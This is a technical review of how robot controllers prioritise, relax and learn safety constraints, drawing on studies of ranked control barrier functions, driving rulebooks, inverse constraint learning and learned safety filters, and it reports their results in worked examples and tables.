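The researchers use their sets in model predictive control, a method that plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. One version requires at least one state in the plan to lie inside the safe set. That state gets one step closer in every cycle, and the controller keeps looking for a later one to replace it. If it doesn't find one in time, it computes a path from the safe state to a standstill, and the robot follows that path. This emergency stop works even if the learned set isn't control-invariant, as long as the arm can stop from every state in the set, the model is correct and the computer finds the path in time.

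In simulation, an arm had to reach targets close to a ball and the ground from 400 starting positions. A controller that planned 15 steps ahead with no condition on the final state failed almost 70 per cent of the time. A controller whose plans all had to end with the arm at rest never failed, but when it planned 45 steps ahead, its total penalty for effort and distance from the target was always more than 30 per cent above the optimum. The version with the emergency stop, also planning 45 steps ahead and with a safety margin above 30 per cent, failed less than 2 per cent of the time, with a penalty 15 to 18 per cent above the optimum. Failures became more common in a separate test in which the masses and other inertial properties of the arm's links differed from the model.

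A real six-joint arm then followed a box held by a person who tried to lead the arm into obstacles. The arm did not break any limits in the recorded run. The test was limited because the 15 cm distance from the box was part of the task, not a safety constraint. Because of friction in the joints, the researchers also planned each step from the previous prediction instead of the arm's measured position.

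Lunardi and colleagues leave it to future work to filter learned policies with these sets. In a ranked controller, the requirement to stay inside the set would belong at the top level, where it would block commands that are harmless now but leave the robot no way to stop. The top level would then depend partly on a neural network, although an expert could keep the written limits at that level too.

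### Putting safety first while values are being learned

A robot can also put safety first when it estimates values. Critics tend to overestimate because training repeatedly selects the action with the highest estimate, which is often the highest only by mistake. The usual remedy is to train several critics and use a value below their average, lowering it further when they disagree. If a robot does this separately for safety and reward, it may become so cautious about reward that it learns slowly.

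Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, propose reducing the safety estimate according to its own uncertainty, and then adjusting the reduction in the reward estimate for the correlation between the two. With the settings they used for walking robots, the reductions are

safety: 0.71σ_c

reward: 0.71σ_r(ρ + √(1 − ρ²)),

where σ_c and σ_r measure how much the critics disagree about safety and reward, and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is zero, the reward estimate falls by 0.71σ_r. For a simulated humanoid, ρ averaged −0.41 during the main part of training, which cuts the reduction to 0.36σ_r. The safety estimate remains just as cautious in both cases.

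Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots ten times with each method and counted the falls in 1,000 test episodes.

| How the method lowers its estimates | One-legged hopper | Two-legged walker | Four-legged "ant" | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest safety and lowest reward estimate from shared critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Separate critics for safety and reward | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
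| Critic with the lowest combined total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

Most of the humanoid's large improvement probably comes from faster learning, because a robot that falls in more than 900 of 1,000 episodes has barely learned to walk. COP-Q made no difference to the ant, which is hard to tip over. Even 31 falls would be too many for a real humanoid working near people, and Li and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

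The safety signal in these tests also included forward speed. When only staying upright counted as safety, COP-Q lost its advantage over separate critics, and training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. The critics' safety estimates were then too similar for the method to estimate the correlation reliably.

COP-Q applies its ranking only to how cautiously the robot estimates safety and reward, not to how it chooses actions. In the walking tests, the policy maximises the sum of the two estimates, so a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh a loss of safety.

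The order of training can also affect the final behaviour without imposing a strict ranking. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a simulated vehicle first learned to reach its target with the highest possible probability of staying safe. Training then adjusted the balance between safety and cost until the vehicle was about as safe as required. The vehicle still took cautious routes, possibly because training started from the safest policy and moved only gradually towards lower-cost ones.

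## What happens when safety rules conflict?

When safety rules conflict, a ranked controller follows the higher-ranked rule and breaks the lower one as little as it can. Experts therefore have to decide in advance which rule ranks higher, and some pairs of rules have no good ordering. A strict ranking can also make the controller accept a large loss at a lower level for a tiny improvement at a higher one.

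Suppose a gripper may move towards a person at no more than 0.1 m/s. A trolley then rolls up behind the gripper, which has to move towards the person at 0.3 m/s or more to stay clear of the trolley, so no speed satisfies both rules.

| How the controller treats the rules | Speed | Person rule | Trolley rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard | No answer | – | – |
| Equal rank, least squares | 0.2 m/s | Broken by 0.1 | Broken by 0.1 |
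| Person ranked first | 0.1 m/s | Met | Broken by 0.2 |
| Trolley ranked first | 0.3 m/s | Broken by 0.2 | Met |

When the rules conflict, an ordinary quadratic program with hard constraints returns no command. If the robot then stops, it breaks the trolley rule by 0.3 m/s, which is worse than the ranked result, and it does no better on the person rule.

Some designers use penalties that grow in proportion to the size of a violation, not its square. *ElastiQP* (2026) recommends these because they relax only the constraints that clash, while squared penalties spread small violations over many constraints. With a weight of 2 on the person rule and 1 on the trolley rule, squared penalties give 0.167 m/s and proportional penalties give exactly 0.1 m/s. The second result matches a strict ranking only because the person rule outweighs the single trolley rule. Three trolley rules with a weight of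 1 each would outweigh the person rule, and the gripper would move at 0.3 m/s. Under a strict ranking, no number of lower rules could override the person rule.

### Relaxing barrier conditions

*Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) studies conflicts between control barrier functions. A robot may already be inside a region it should avoid. The barrier function for that region, h₂, is then negative, and its barrier condition requires the robot to leave at some minimum rate. If a more important barrier condition forbids that motion, the optimization program has no solution.

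Their relaxed program keeps the first condition hard and adds a slack variable δ ≥ 0 to the second:

minimise λ_u‖u* − u‖² + λ_δδ², subject to ḣ₁ ≥ −α₁h₁ and ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂ − δ.

Here u* is the command that would follow the planned path, and λ_u and λ_δ are weights. The program has a solution whenever the first condition can be met, but it weighs the second safety rule against the task. Suppose the planned command in the trolley example is to stand still. If λ_δ is a quarter of λ_u, the gripper moves forwards at 0.06 m/s, although the person rule would allow 0.1 m/s. It reaches that speed only if λ_δ is at least half of λ_u.

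Lee and colleagues' hierarchical program first finds the command that would satisfy the second rule on its own, and calculates how fast h₂ would change under that command. It then penalises the gap between this rate and the actual one. With more than two rules, a cascade solves one such program per rule, in order of importance, and fixes each gap before solving the next. They prefer this to a single program with a weight for every gap, because badly chosen weights can protect a lower rule at the expense of a higher one.

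The cascade is less strict than a hierarchical quadratic program. Every stage still includes the path-following term, so the optimizer can still relax a lower-ranked safety rule to follow the path more closely, as it did at 0.06 m/s. The cascade also fixes each gap with an equality constraint, which uses up a degree of freedom even when the robot has room to spare.

Lee and colleagues tested both programs on a four-legged robot. Its planned path led past a region of heavy boxes and through a region of artificial turf with a lighter box in the middle. The rule for avoiding the heavy boxes ranked higher. The robot bumped into the lighter box under the relaxed program and walked around it under the hierarchical one, reaching the goal both times. The weights probably explain much of this difference, because when the rules conflict and the planned command breaks the lower one, the two programs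 give the same result if their weights are equal. In simulation, very large weights on the lower rule sent the robot so far off its path that it had trouble getting back, so the researchers chose the weights by random search.

### Which limits may give way near a person?

Luo and colleagues set safety limits for a robot arm held by a handle. Only the cap on kinetic energy can be relaxed, and it normally ranks below the feel of the handle. The researchers tested this ranking on a real seven-joint arm whose controller behaves like a 200 N/m spring at the handle.

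The first test began with a sudden 20 cm shift in the spring's resting point, which stores 4 joules. A single-level program with a hard energy cap kept the arm within the cap but changed the force at the handle, because the smallest change in joint torques isn't necessarily the smallest change at the handle. The ranked controller left the force at the handle exactly as designed. It adjusted the arm's spare motion to limit the energy and let the energy exceed the cap when that wasn't enough.

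In the second test, software simulated a force on the handle that swung back and forth, reaching 25 N in each direction. This time the researchers also tried the reverse order. With the energy cap first, the arm stayed within the cap but the feel of the handle changed. Putting the handle first preserved its feel better, but the energy sometimes exceeded the cap. The controller therefore follows whichever order it is given, but neither test involved a person pulling on the handle, so the results don't show which order is better for a patient.

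Safety rules can also be ranked by what they protect. In *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025) rank constraints by how critical each part of the human body is, and relax the less critical ones first. They tested this on a real robot arm, using a camera to track the person's pose.

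Limits that can never give way may still conflict with each other. Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the person away from such situations, for instance through a virtual-reality headset. By contrast, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, never treat a situation as infeasible for a self-driving car. Even if every outcome is terrible, the car has to choose the least terrible one. Each of their rules therefore measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body. If the rule only recorded whether a collision happened, it would give the car no reason to brake once a collision was certain. Measuring energy does give it a reason, because halving the car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

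### Can experts rank every rule?

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving rules, from avoiding pedestrians to accelerating smoothly. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to put 19 rules in a strict order. The paper reports more than 10³⁵ possible orders, which only makes sense if some rules may stay unranked. Even so, an expert who could compare any two rules could sort all 19 with about 60 comparisons. The main difficulty is that some comparisons have no sensible answer, such as whether the left edge of a lane matters more than the right.

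Censi and colleagues therefore allow a partial order, in which some pairs of rules have no ranking. Suppose an obstacle partly blocks a car's lane. The car can stay in its lane and pass too close to the obstacle, or keep its distance and cross the lane marking. It should follow whichever rule ranks higher, lane keeping or clearance. If nobody has ranked the two rules, either path is acceptable. Leaving them unranked differs from giving them equal rank, which lets a designer merge them into a weighted sum.

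The car still has to take one of the paths, so somebody has to make any choice the partial order leaves open. At nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where Censi and colleagues worked, developers ranked the remaining pairs of rules until the order was complete. Censi and colleagues write that, ideally, national regulations would set the main priorities first. With a partial order, regulators can leave out the choices they have no view on.

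### Letting a network fill the gaps

*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) leaves those choices to a neural network. The designer writes the partial order, and the network learns by imitating a controller that demonstrates the task. Each safety rule then corrects the network's command, from the lowest-ranked rule to the highest, so the last correction always takes precedence. In the trolley example, the trolley rule changes a command to stand still to 0.3 m/s, and the person rule then changes it to 0.1 m/s.

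Unranked rules can be applied in any sequence, so three obstacles with no ranking among them allow six sequences. The network proposes a command for each sequence, corrects it according to that sequence, and learns either to select one result or to average them. Selecting one always follows the designer's ranking, but averaging is guaranteed to do so only under extra conditions.

Each correction is a simple formula, so the method is fast, but it can break a lower-priority rule unnecessarily. Suppose the lower rule requires the first joint to turn at 0.1 rad/s or more, and a higher rule requires the second joint to turn at least 0.1 rad/s faster than the first. Starting from (0, 0), the correction for the lower rule moves the command to (0.1, 0). The correction for the higher rule then moves it to (0, 0.1), which breaks the lower rule again. A hierarchical quadratic program would find (0.1,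 0.2), which satisfies both.

The guarantee for unranked rules also requires that correcting for one rule never breaks another. Wong and colleagues state that rules pushing the robot in opposite directions must be ranked or merged. The person and trolley rules are such a pair. A partial order therefore lets experts leave compatible rules unranked, but they still have to decide how to resolve real conflicts.

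The researchers tested PoSafeNet in three simulations, with 100 runs in each. In the first, a wheeled robot had to pass three unranked obstacles while noise disturbed its controls. PoSafeNet always produced a command and never entered an obstacle. One alternative, which enforced all the constraints at once without slack, produced a command at every step in only 44 per cent of runs. Another, which allowed slack, was also safe in every run, but took 6.6 seconds of computing per run, compared with 0.3 for the version of PoSafeNet that selects one sequence. In the second simulation, a two-joint arm had to prioritise its joint limits over avoiding an obstacle. PoSafeNet satisfied both constraints, while the best alternative kept to the joint limits but entered the obstacle.

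In the third simulation, a car drove from camera images past two obstacles. Wong and colleagues compared different orders of the same rules.

| Order of the rules | Runs with a crash | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions first, lane edges in a fixed sequence | 0% | 32% |
| Lane keeping first | 59% | 0% |
| Collisions first, network selects a sequence | 0% | 37% |
| Collisions first, network averages the sequences | 0% | 20% |

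Putting the lane rule first caused crashes in most runs, even though the collision rule was unchanged. The order of the two lane edges had a much smaller effect, and only averaging reduced the time outside the lane. When a network chose the order, the car spent slightly more time outside the lane than it did with a fixed order, but didn't stray nearly as far. Wong and colleagues describe safety in the driving test as an empirical result because the conditions for their proof may not hold there.

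### Is a strict ranking too strict?

A strict ranking lets a trivial gain in the top objective justify any loss in the objectives below it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge this problem with lexicographic objectives in general, and consider them appropriate only when objectives cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. Ranking limits instead of probabilities usually avoids the problem, but it returns when the top limit can barely be met or cannot be met at all.

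Suppose an arm must retreat from a person's head, and the top rule is

(speed of joint 1) + 0.01 × (speed of joint 2) ≥ 1.01.

Neither joint can turn faster than 1 rad/s. The second rule protects the person's hand by forbidding joint 2 from turning forwards. With joint 1 at full speed and joint 2 still, the arm misses the top rule by 0.01, or about 1 per cent. Under a strict ranking, the controller turns joint 2 towards the hand at full speed to remove that 1 per cent.

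The same strictness can stop a robot from doing its task at all. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a simulated robot planned by sampling many possible motions and refining the best. When its task ranked below two constraints on where it could go, the robot could satisfy both constraints by stalling. When the researchers gave progress a higher priority, the robot reached its goal in all 40 runs and broke only the lower-ranked constraint. A planner that weighted both constraints equally also reached the goal every time, but often broke the more important one. Ranking the task higher is reasonable if the lower constraint only keeps the robot out of a reserved area, but not if it prevents injuries.

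Tolerances like the ε in PSQD are the simplest remedy, and Skalse and colleagues define a version of the ranking with a tolerance at each level. In the example of the retreating arm, each 0.001 of tolerance on the top rule reduces joint 2's speed by 0.1 rad/s, and a tolerance of 0.01 lets the joint stay still. A tolerance can be easy to state. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a journey at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible. It also notes that the tolerances that guarantee convergence for one learning algorithm are usually too tight to express what users want.

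Several rules can also share a level. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts driving rules into classes of equal priority and ranks only the classes. Chang and colleagues sort their 19 rules into seven groups and let users reorder whole groups. Rules that share a level can be traded against each other, so the arm could retreat slightly more slowly to spare the hand. The designer then has to choose weights within the level and deal with the difficulties they bring. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that an ordinary weighted sum is the extreme case, with every rule on one level.

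A third remedy is to let the order of the rules depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues, for example, would let an ambulance on duty put progress above the rules about which side of the road to use. They compared their standard order with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving situations. The standard order agreed with the majority in 81 per cent of cases, and choosing the best order for each situation raised this to 86 per cent. The gain may be smaller in new situations, because the researchers chose and scored these orders using the same judgements. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the standard order did.

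In one situation, several pedestrians came very close to the car. The standard order favoured swerving to keep more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish between violations the car causes and those that others cause. Censi and colleagues had already made this distinction for collisions, giving higher priority to avoiding those that would be the car's fault.

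If the order of the rules changes with the situation, the robot must be able to recognise the situation. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a caregiving robot that selects hard and soft constraints from a description of the scene, then enforces the hard ones strictly and relaxes the soft ones when necessary. If the robot misreads the scene, it may apply the wrong constraints, and the 59 per cent crash rate in the driving test shows how dangerous the wrong order can be. It is safer to keep the most critical rules fixed at the top and reorder only the lower ones, as Chang and colleagues did when they looked for the best order in each situation.

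## How do robots learn safety constraints from data, and where do these fail?

Robots can learn safety constraints from demonstrations, from past failures, or from examples of good and bad commands. This helps with dangers that are hard to write as formulas, and it greatly reduced accidents in many tests. Learned constraints are least reliable in situations unlike their training data, where the robot may mistake a danger for a safe state.

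A household robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that users easily forget to specify such rules because a human helper would already know them. Some rules are also hard to express mathematically, such as which ground an off-road vehicle should avoid so that it doesn't tip over.

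### Inferring constraints from what an expert avoids

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrations and a known reward. If an expert passes up an easy way to earn more reward, a constraint probably forbids it. For example, suppose a person guides a robot's gripper across a desk while it holds a mug of coffee. The reward favours the shortest path, but the person goes around a laptop. The detour suggests a constraint against carrying coffee over the laptop.

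1. It trains a policy to maximise the reward without any constraint. The policy carries the mug straight over the laptop.
2. It looks for the constraint that penalises this policy most, compared with the expert. The result forbids the space above the laptop.
3. It trains the policy again under the new constraint. The policy may find another shortcut that the expert avoided.
4. It repeats the process, each time choosing a constraint that separates the expert from all the policies so far.

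Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of these constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. In simulation, a four-legged robot learned the correct speed limit in one test and the correct boundary line in another. The researchers had restricted the algorithm to linear functions of the speed or the position, so the form of the limit was given in advance. When they added noise to the expert's movements, the learned constraint was no longer exact, but the policy still outperformed the expert and was just as safe.

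### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

If the desk is divided into 100 squares, the laptop covers 6 of them and the expert's path crosses 12 others. A constraint that forbids only the laptop's squares explains the demonstration, but so does one that also forbids any selection of the remaining 82. About 5 × 10²⁴ constraints therefore explain the demonstration equally well. The tightest forbids every square except the 12 on the path, so the robot could only repeat the demonstration.

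When the policy explores widely, as many policies do in training, the algorithm tends to forbid every square the expert did not visit. The policy then visits every square, so forbidding those squares is the easiest way to separate it from the expert.

Identifying the true constraint exactly takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for a robot that can move in four directions on a grid of 100 squares. Each policy must be optimal for its task, and the constraint must restrict it, because an expert that would never have violated the constraint anyway provides no evidence about it. They call exact recovery a "red herring" for realistic problems and aim for safe behaviour instead.

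Demonstrations of several tasks in the same place narrow down which constraints the robot could infer. If someone fetches a book from the left side of the desk, the robot learns that this side is allowed. Kim and colleagues tested the idea on ten tasks with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From one task, the algorithm learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the constraints did not work either. When the algorithm learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls. Their theory also covers new tasks from the same source as the old ones. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks.

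Choosing the demonstrations well also helps. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks start and goal positions for which a new demonstration should reduce its uncertainty about the constraint.

An expert may also avoid something for reasons unrelated to safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with experts whose control interface makes their movements slow and segmented, although the robot can move quickly and smoothly. An algorithm that treats anything the expert doesn't do as forbidden would learn a speed limit that reflects only the interface.

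### Constraints that suit only one robot

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning finds the states from which the demonstrating robot can no longer avoid failure. A safe expert never enters these states, so even with perfect demonstrations, a learner cannot distinguish them from the obstacle itself.

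The gripper from the earlier example moves at 1 m/s and needs 25 cm to stop. Its demonstrations never show it moving towards the wall at that speed when it is less than 25 cm away, so the learned constraint forbids this. A gripper that brakes five times as hard can stop within 5 cm, but the same constraint would make it slow down 20 cm earlier than necessary.

Transferring a constraint from the second gripper to the first carries a different risk, because the constraint permits 1 m/s at 10 cm from the wall, where the first gripper can no longer stop in time. Qadri and colleagues show that a policy can still use a constraint learned from a very agile robot if the policy plans far enough ahead to allow for its own robot's slower braking. A controller that checks only the current state would detect the problem too late.

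The researchers tested the theory on two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, with about 200 demonstrations for each. For both cars, the learned constraint roughly matched a separate calculation of the states from which failure is inevitable, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. The researchers suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, which should come closer to the obstacle's real outline.

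### Imagining the shortcuts

Training a policy to search for shortcuts can cause accidents. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by searching in a model of how the robot moves, learned from safe demonstrations. The method makes small random changes to the expert's commands and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If a changed sequence would have produced more long-term reward, the method assumes that the sequence breaks a constraint. This inference is valid if the expert's behaviour is the best possible and the predictions are correct.

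In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured how closely the learned map of forbidden areas overlapped the true one, dividing the area that both maps marked by the area that either marked. The average overlap was 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. They then planned routes with each map and measured the share of time the robot spent in forbidden areas.

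| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

Even with the true map, the robot committed some violations because it sometimes cut corners. Learning from safe data alone clearly worked better than the older method, but the arm still spent 4 to 9 per cent of its time inside obstacles, which would soon break a real one. On five simulated walking, running and hopping tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. It requires a known reward, and its predictions may be wrong for movements unlike the demonstrations.

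If an expert supplies the form of the constraint, one demonstration may be enough to learn its numerical value. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a rule that a robot's position must not fall below a limit, which was −3 in both tests below.

| Simulated robot | Limit from one demonstration | Limit from ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Four-legged walker | −2.05 | −3.99 |

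Three of these limits are stricter than necessary. The fourth, −3.99, would let the walker go almost one unit into the forbidden area.

Learned constraints can also carry over to new conditions. In *ILCL* (2025), the algorithm learned rules about the order and timing of events, written as logical formulas. A real robot arm was then tested on inserting a peg into holes tilted at angles that weren't in the demonstrations. For each angle, the robot spent four hours learning a new policy under the same rules, then inserted the peg while keeping it in steady contact with the hole.

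### Learning from failures

Safe demonstrations don't show what an accident looks like. In their 2020 paper *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues gave robots recordings of violations before task training began. People collected these on purpose, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle.

From the recordings, the robot trains a safety critic, which estimates the risk of taking an action a in a state s. Let c be 1 if the robot is violating a constraint now and 0 if not. The critic learns

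risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (expected risk at the next step),

where γ is the discount factor. A task policy proposes each action. If its risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, acts instead. Safety therefore ranks above reward, as in the hierarchies described earlier, but the limit is an estimate.

On the real robot in the study, γ was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the risk is 0.028, and the task policy stays in control. A robot that needs more than five steps to avoid a collision would therefore react too late, even with a perfect critic. Raising γ gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value made safe and unsafe states harder to tell apart.

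The Recovery RL paper compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a real surgical research robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. For a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others, the researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them with violations, but 1,000 steps were enough for good results. For the real robot, they supplied 6,000 steps, 649 of them with violations.

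Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred.

| Task | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|
| Block extraction, simulated | 95–98% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle, simulated | 27–55% |
| Obstacle avoidance from images, real robot | 0% |

In the first task, the critic nearly always flagged the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the accident. A person alerted by the critic could have stepped in. On the real robot, the critic missed the danger every time, so nobody would have received a warning. That result comes from only three training runs, but it shows that a critic can detect danger reliably in one setting and miss it in another.

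### Learning a limit on each command

In the earlier paper *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018), Pham, De Magistris and colleagues trained a network to output a few linear inequalities for the robot's current state. These have the same form as written constraints, and a quadratic program enforces them in the same way, so an expert could place them at any level of a ranked controller.

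The network learns inequalities from commands labelled good or bad. A good command must satisfy every inequality, and a bad one must break at least one. Suppose that, at some distance from a wall, approaching at 0.05 m/s is labelled good and 0.3 m/s bad. Any speed limit between the two fits both examples, so the network needs many examples near the true boundary.

In the first test, a person steered a dot through a simulated two-dimensional maze 500 times, which gave 7,228 good examples. The researchers generated 15,994 bad ones, partly by finding moves that would hit an obstacle and partly by reversing the person's moves. Treating reversed moves as bad was questionable, because turning back is often safe and a robot may need to do it to escape. With the learned limits, the dot both started and finished with higher rewards.

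Pham and colleagues avoided relying on a person by adding a recovery policy that sorts the examples into good and bad while the robot learns its task. The computer puts the robot back into a doubtful state, and the recovery policy tries to keep it from failing for a set number of steps. If it succeeds, the command that led to that state counts as good. If it fails several times, the command counts as bad, although a better recovery policy might have succeeded. Returning a robot to an exact state is easy in simulation but often impossible in reality, particularly after something has broken.

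The learned limits were inaccurate at first because there were few examples, so the researchers applied them only some of the time, at a rate equal to the share of examples the limits classified correctly. At 80 per cent accuracy, one command in five would reach the robot uncorrected. This is acceptable in a simulated maze, but it reduces protection early in training, when a real robot needs it most.

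### Learned filters in unfamiliar situations

Newer filters work from camera images and cover accidents such as spills and falling blocks. They use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how each action will change that list. The filter uses these predictions to learn how close the robot would come to failure if it did its best to avoid failing. If the robot would come too close, a safer policy takes over.

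A world model can make nonsensical predictions about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one on data from a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside. A safety filter trained on such predictions would classify the area as safe.

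The proposed remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much they disagree. It discounts the disagreement that comes from ordinary randomness and treats strong remaining disagreement as a failure to avoid. The researchers tested it from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

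| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned filter, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same, but counting ordinary randomness too | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures by half compared with no filter, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. Seo and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee zero failures. They set the disagreement threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to choose a value that familiar cases rarely exceed. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

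Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect warning, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) let a simulated car drive onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks all predicted the normal speed, so their predictions agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal call this being "confidently wrong". A rival method, ACoFi, checks whether the filter's safety estimates are consistent with each other. Those estimates stayed consistent while the car sped up, and the car crashed under ACoFi too.

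Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. Suppose the model predicts that the car will be 12 cm from an obstacle at the next step, and recent predictions have been wrong by up to 5 cm. The filter then acts on the most dangerous position within 5 cm of the prediction, which is 7 cm from the obstacle. The real method does this with the model's compressed description of the scene rather than with positions. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

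They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In each trial, the arm replayed a recorded movement while a filter monitored it for failure.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | Many, with every method |
| Sudden jerk | Many with UNISafe and the new method, few with the others |
| Camera images ten steps old | Many with the new method, at most half as many with any other |

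At 15 steps a second, the old images were about two-thirds of a second out of date. Each one looked normal by itself, which may be why UNISafe responded too weakly. The results under changed conditions were less one-sided in simulation, where UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new method completed the task most often.

The new filter becomes more cautious only after its predictions start to go wrong, which may be too late if the first error causes an accident. It also relies on the same learned idea of what counts as failure, so a hazard missing from the training data could still look harmless. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance for it. With the settings for the real arm, the limit for a long run is 45 per cent of steps, and it holds with a probability of 75 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the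 calibration runs.

That assumption is harder to satisfy around people because they react to the robot. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a filter that infers what others nearby intend to do, which allows the robot to move more freely. Its guarantee covers typical cases rather than the worst case, and may fail if the robot's behaviour changes how people act. The paper suggests switching to a more cautious filter that doesn't rely on inferred intentions whenever the inferences become unreliable.

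## Do predefined constraints hold up better in unexpected situations?

Predefined constraints have a clear advantage when a robot reaches a posture or speed that did not occur in training, because the same formula still applies. They have no such advantage when an obstacle is missing from the controller's model, and they fail when errors in the model, sensors or motors exceed the safety margin. No study appears to have tested predefined and learned constraints under the same change in conditions, so the evidence for preferring predefined ones is indirect.

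### The argument from extrapolation

In the wall example, the expert's formula keeps the gripper's reference point no more than 0.72 m in front of the arm's base. The formula does not include height, so the same limit applies at 0.4 m and 1.2 m above the table, regardless of where the robot moved in training.

A network that learns the wall's position from examples has to extrapolate beyond them. Suppose all its examples came from heights between 0.2 and 0.6 m, and its estimate is exact at 0.4 m but drifts by 5 cm for each metre above or below that. Within the training range, the error is at most 1 cm, which a test would hardly reveal. At 1.2 m, the error is 4 cm, twice the margin the expert allowed for errors.

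The written limit still needs correct inputs and motors that carry out the controller's commands, so whether it holds depends on what is unexpected.

| What is unexpected | Example | Effect on the written limit |
|---|---|---|
| State | The arm starts from a posture it never took in training | It applies unchanged |
| Obstacle | Someone parks a trolley beside the arm | It covers the trolley only after a person or a sensor adds it |
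| Disturbance | Someone pushes the arm towards the wall | It applies, but the motors may be too weak or too slow to comply |
| Model or sensor error | The wall is 3 cm closer than the map shows | The controller enforces it in the wrong place |

### How far do learned limits stretch?

A learned limit can work in new situations if its training data vary in the right way. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) tested a planner with a barrier function that a network had learned. When only the obstacle's position varied, the planner succeeded in 83.8 per cent of tests, which was better than with a barrier learned for one fixed obstacle. When the obstacle's radius and height varied too, success fell to 33.0 per cent at best. The researchers attribute this partly to having only 15,000 recorded examples for a function of 11 inputs. A written distance formula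 takes the radius and height as inputs and needs no examples.

Bhave and Khound (2026) point out in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that engineers usually verify a learned barrier for only one arrangement of obstacles. The paper describes the robot's state relative to each obstacle and proves when a barrier learned in these terms works for other arrangements. The description must contain everything that determines how it will change. Distance alone is not enough, because a robot 10 cm from an obstacle may be standing still or speeding towards it. In the paper's simulations, some descriptions that did not meet this requirement let vehicles enter obstacles. With a suitable description, a simulated quadrotor used its barrier on new maps without retraining.

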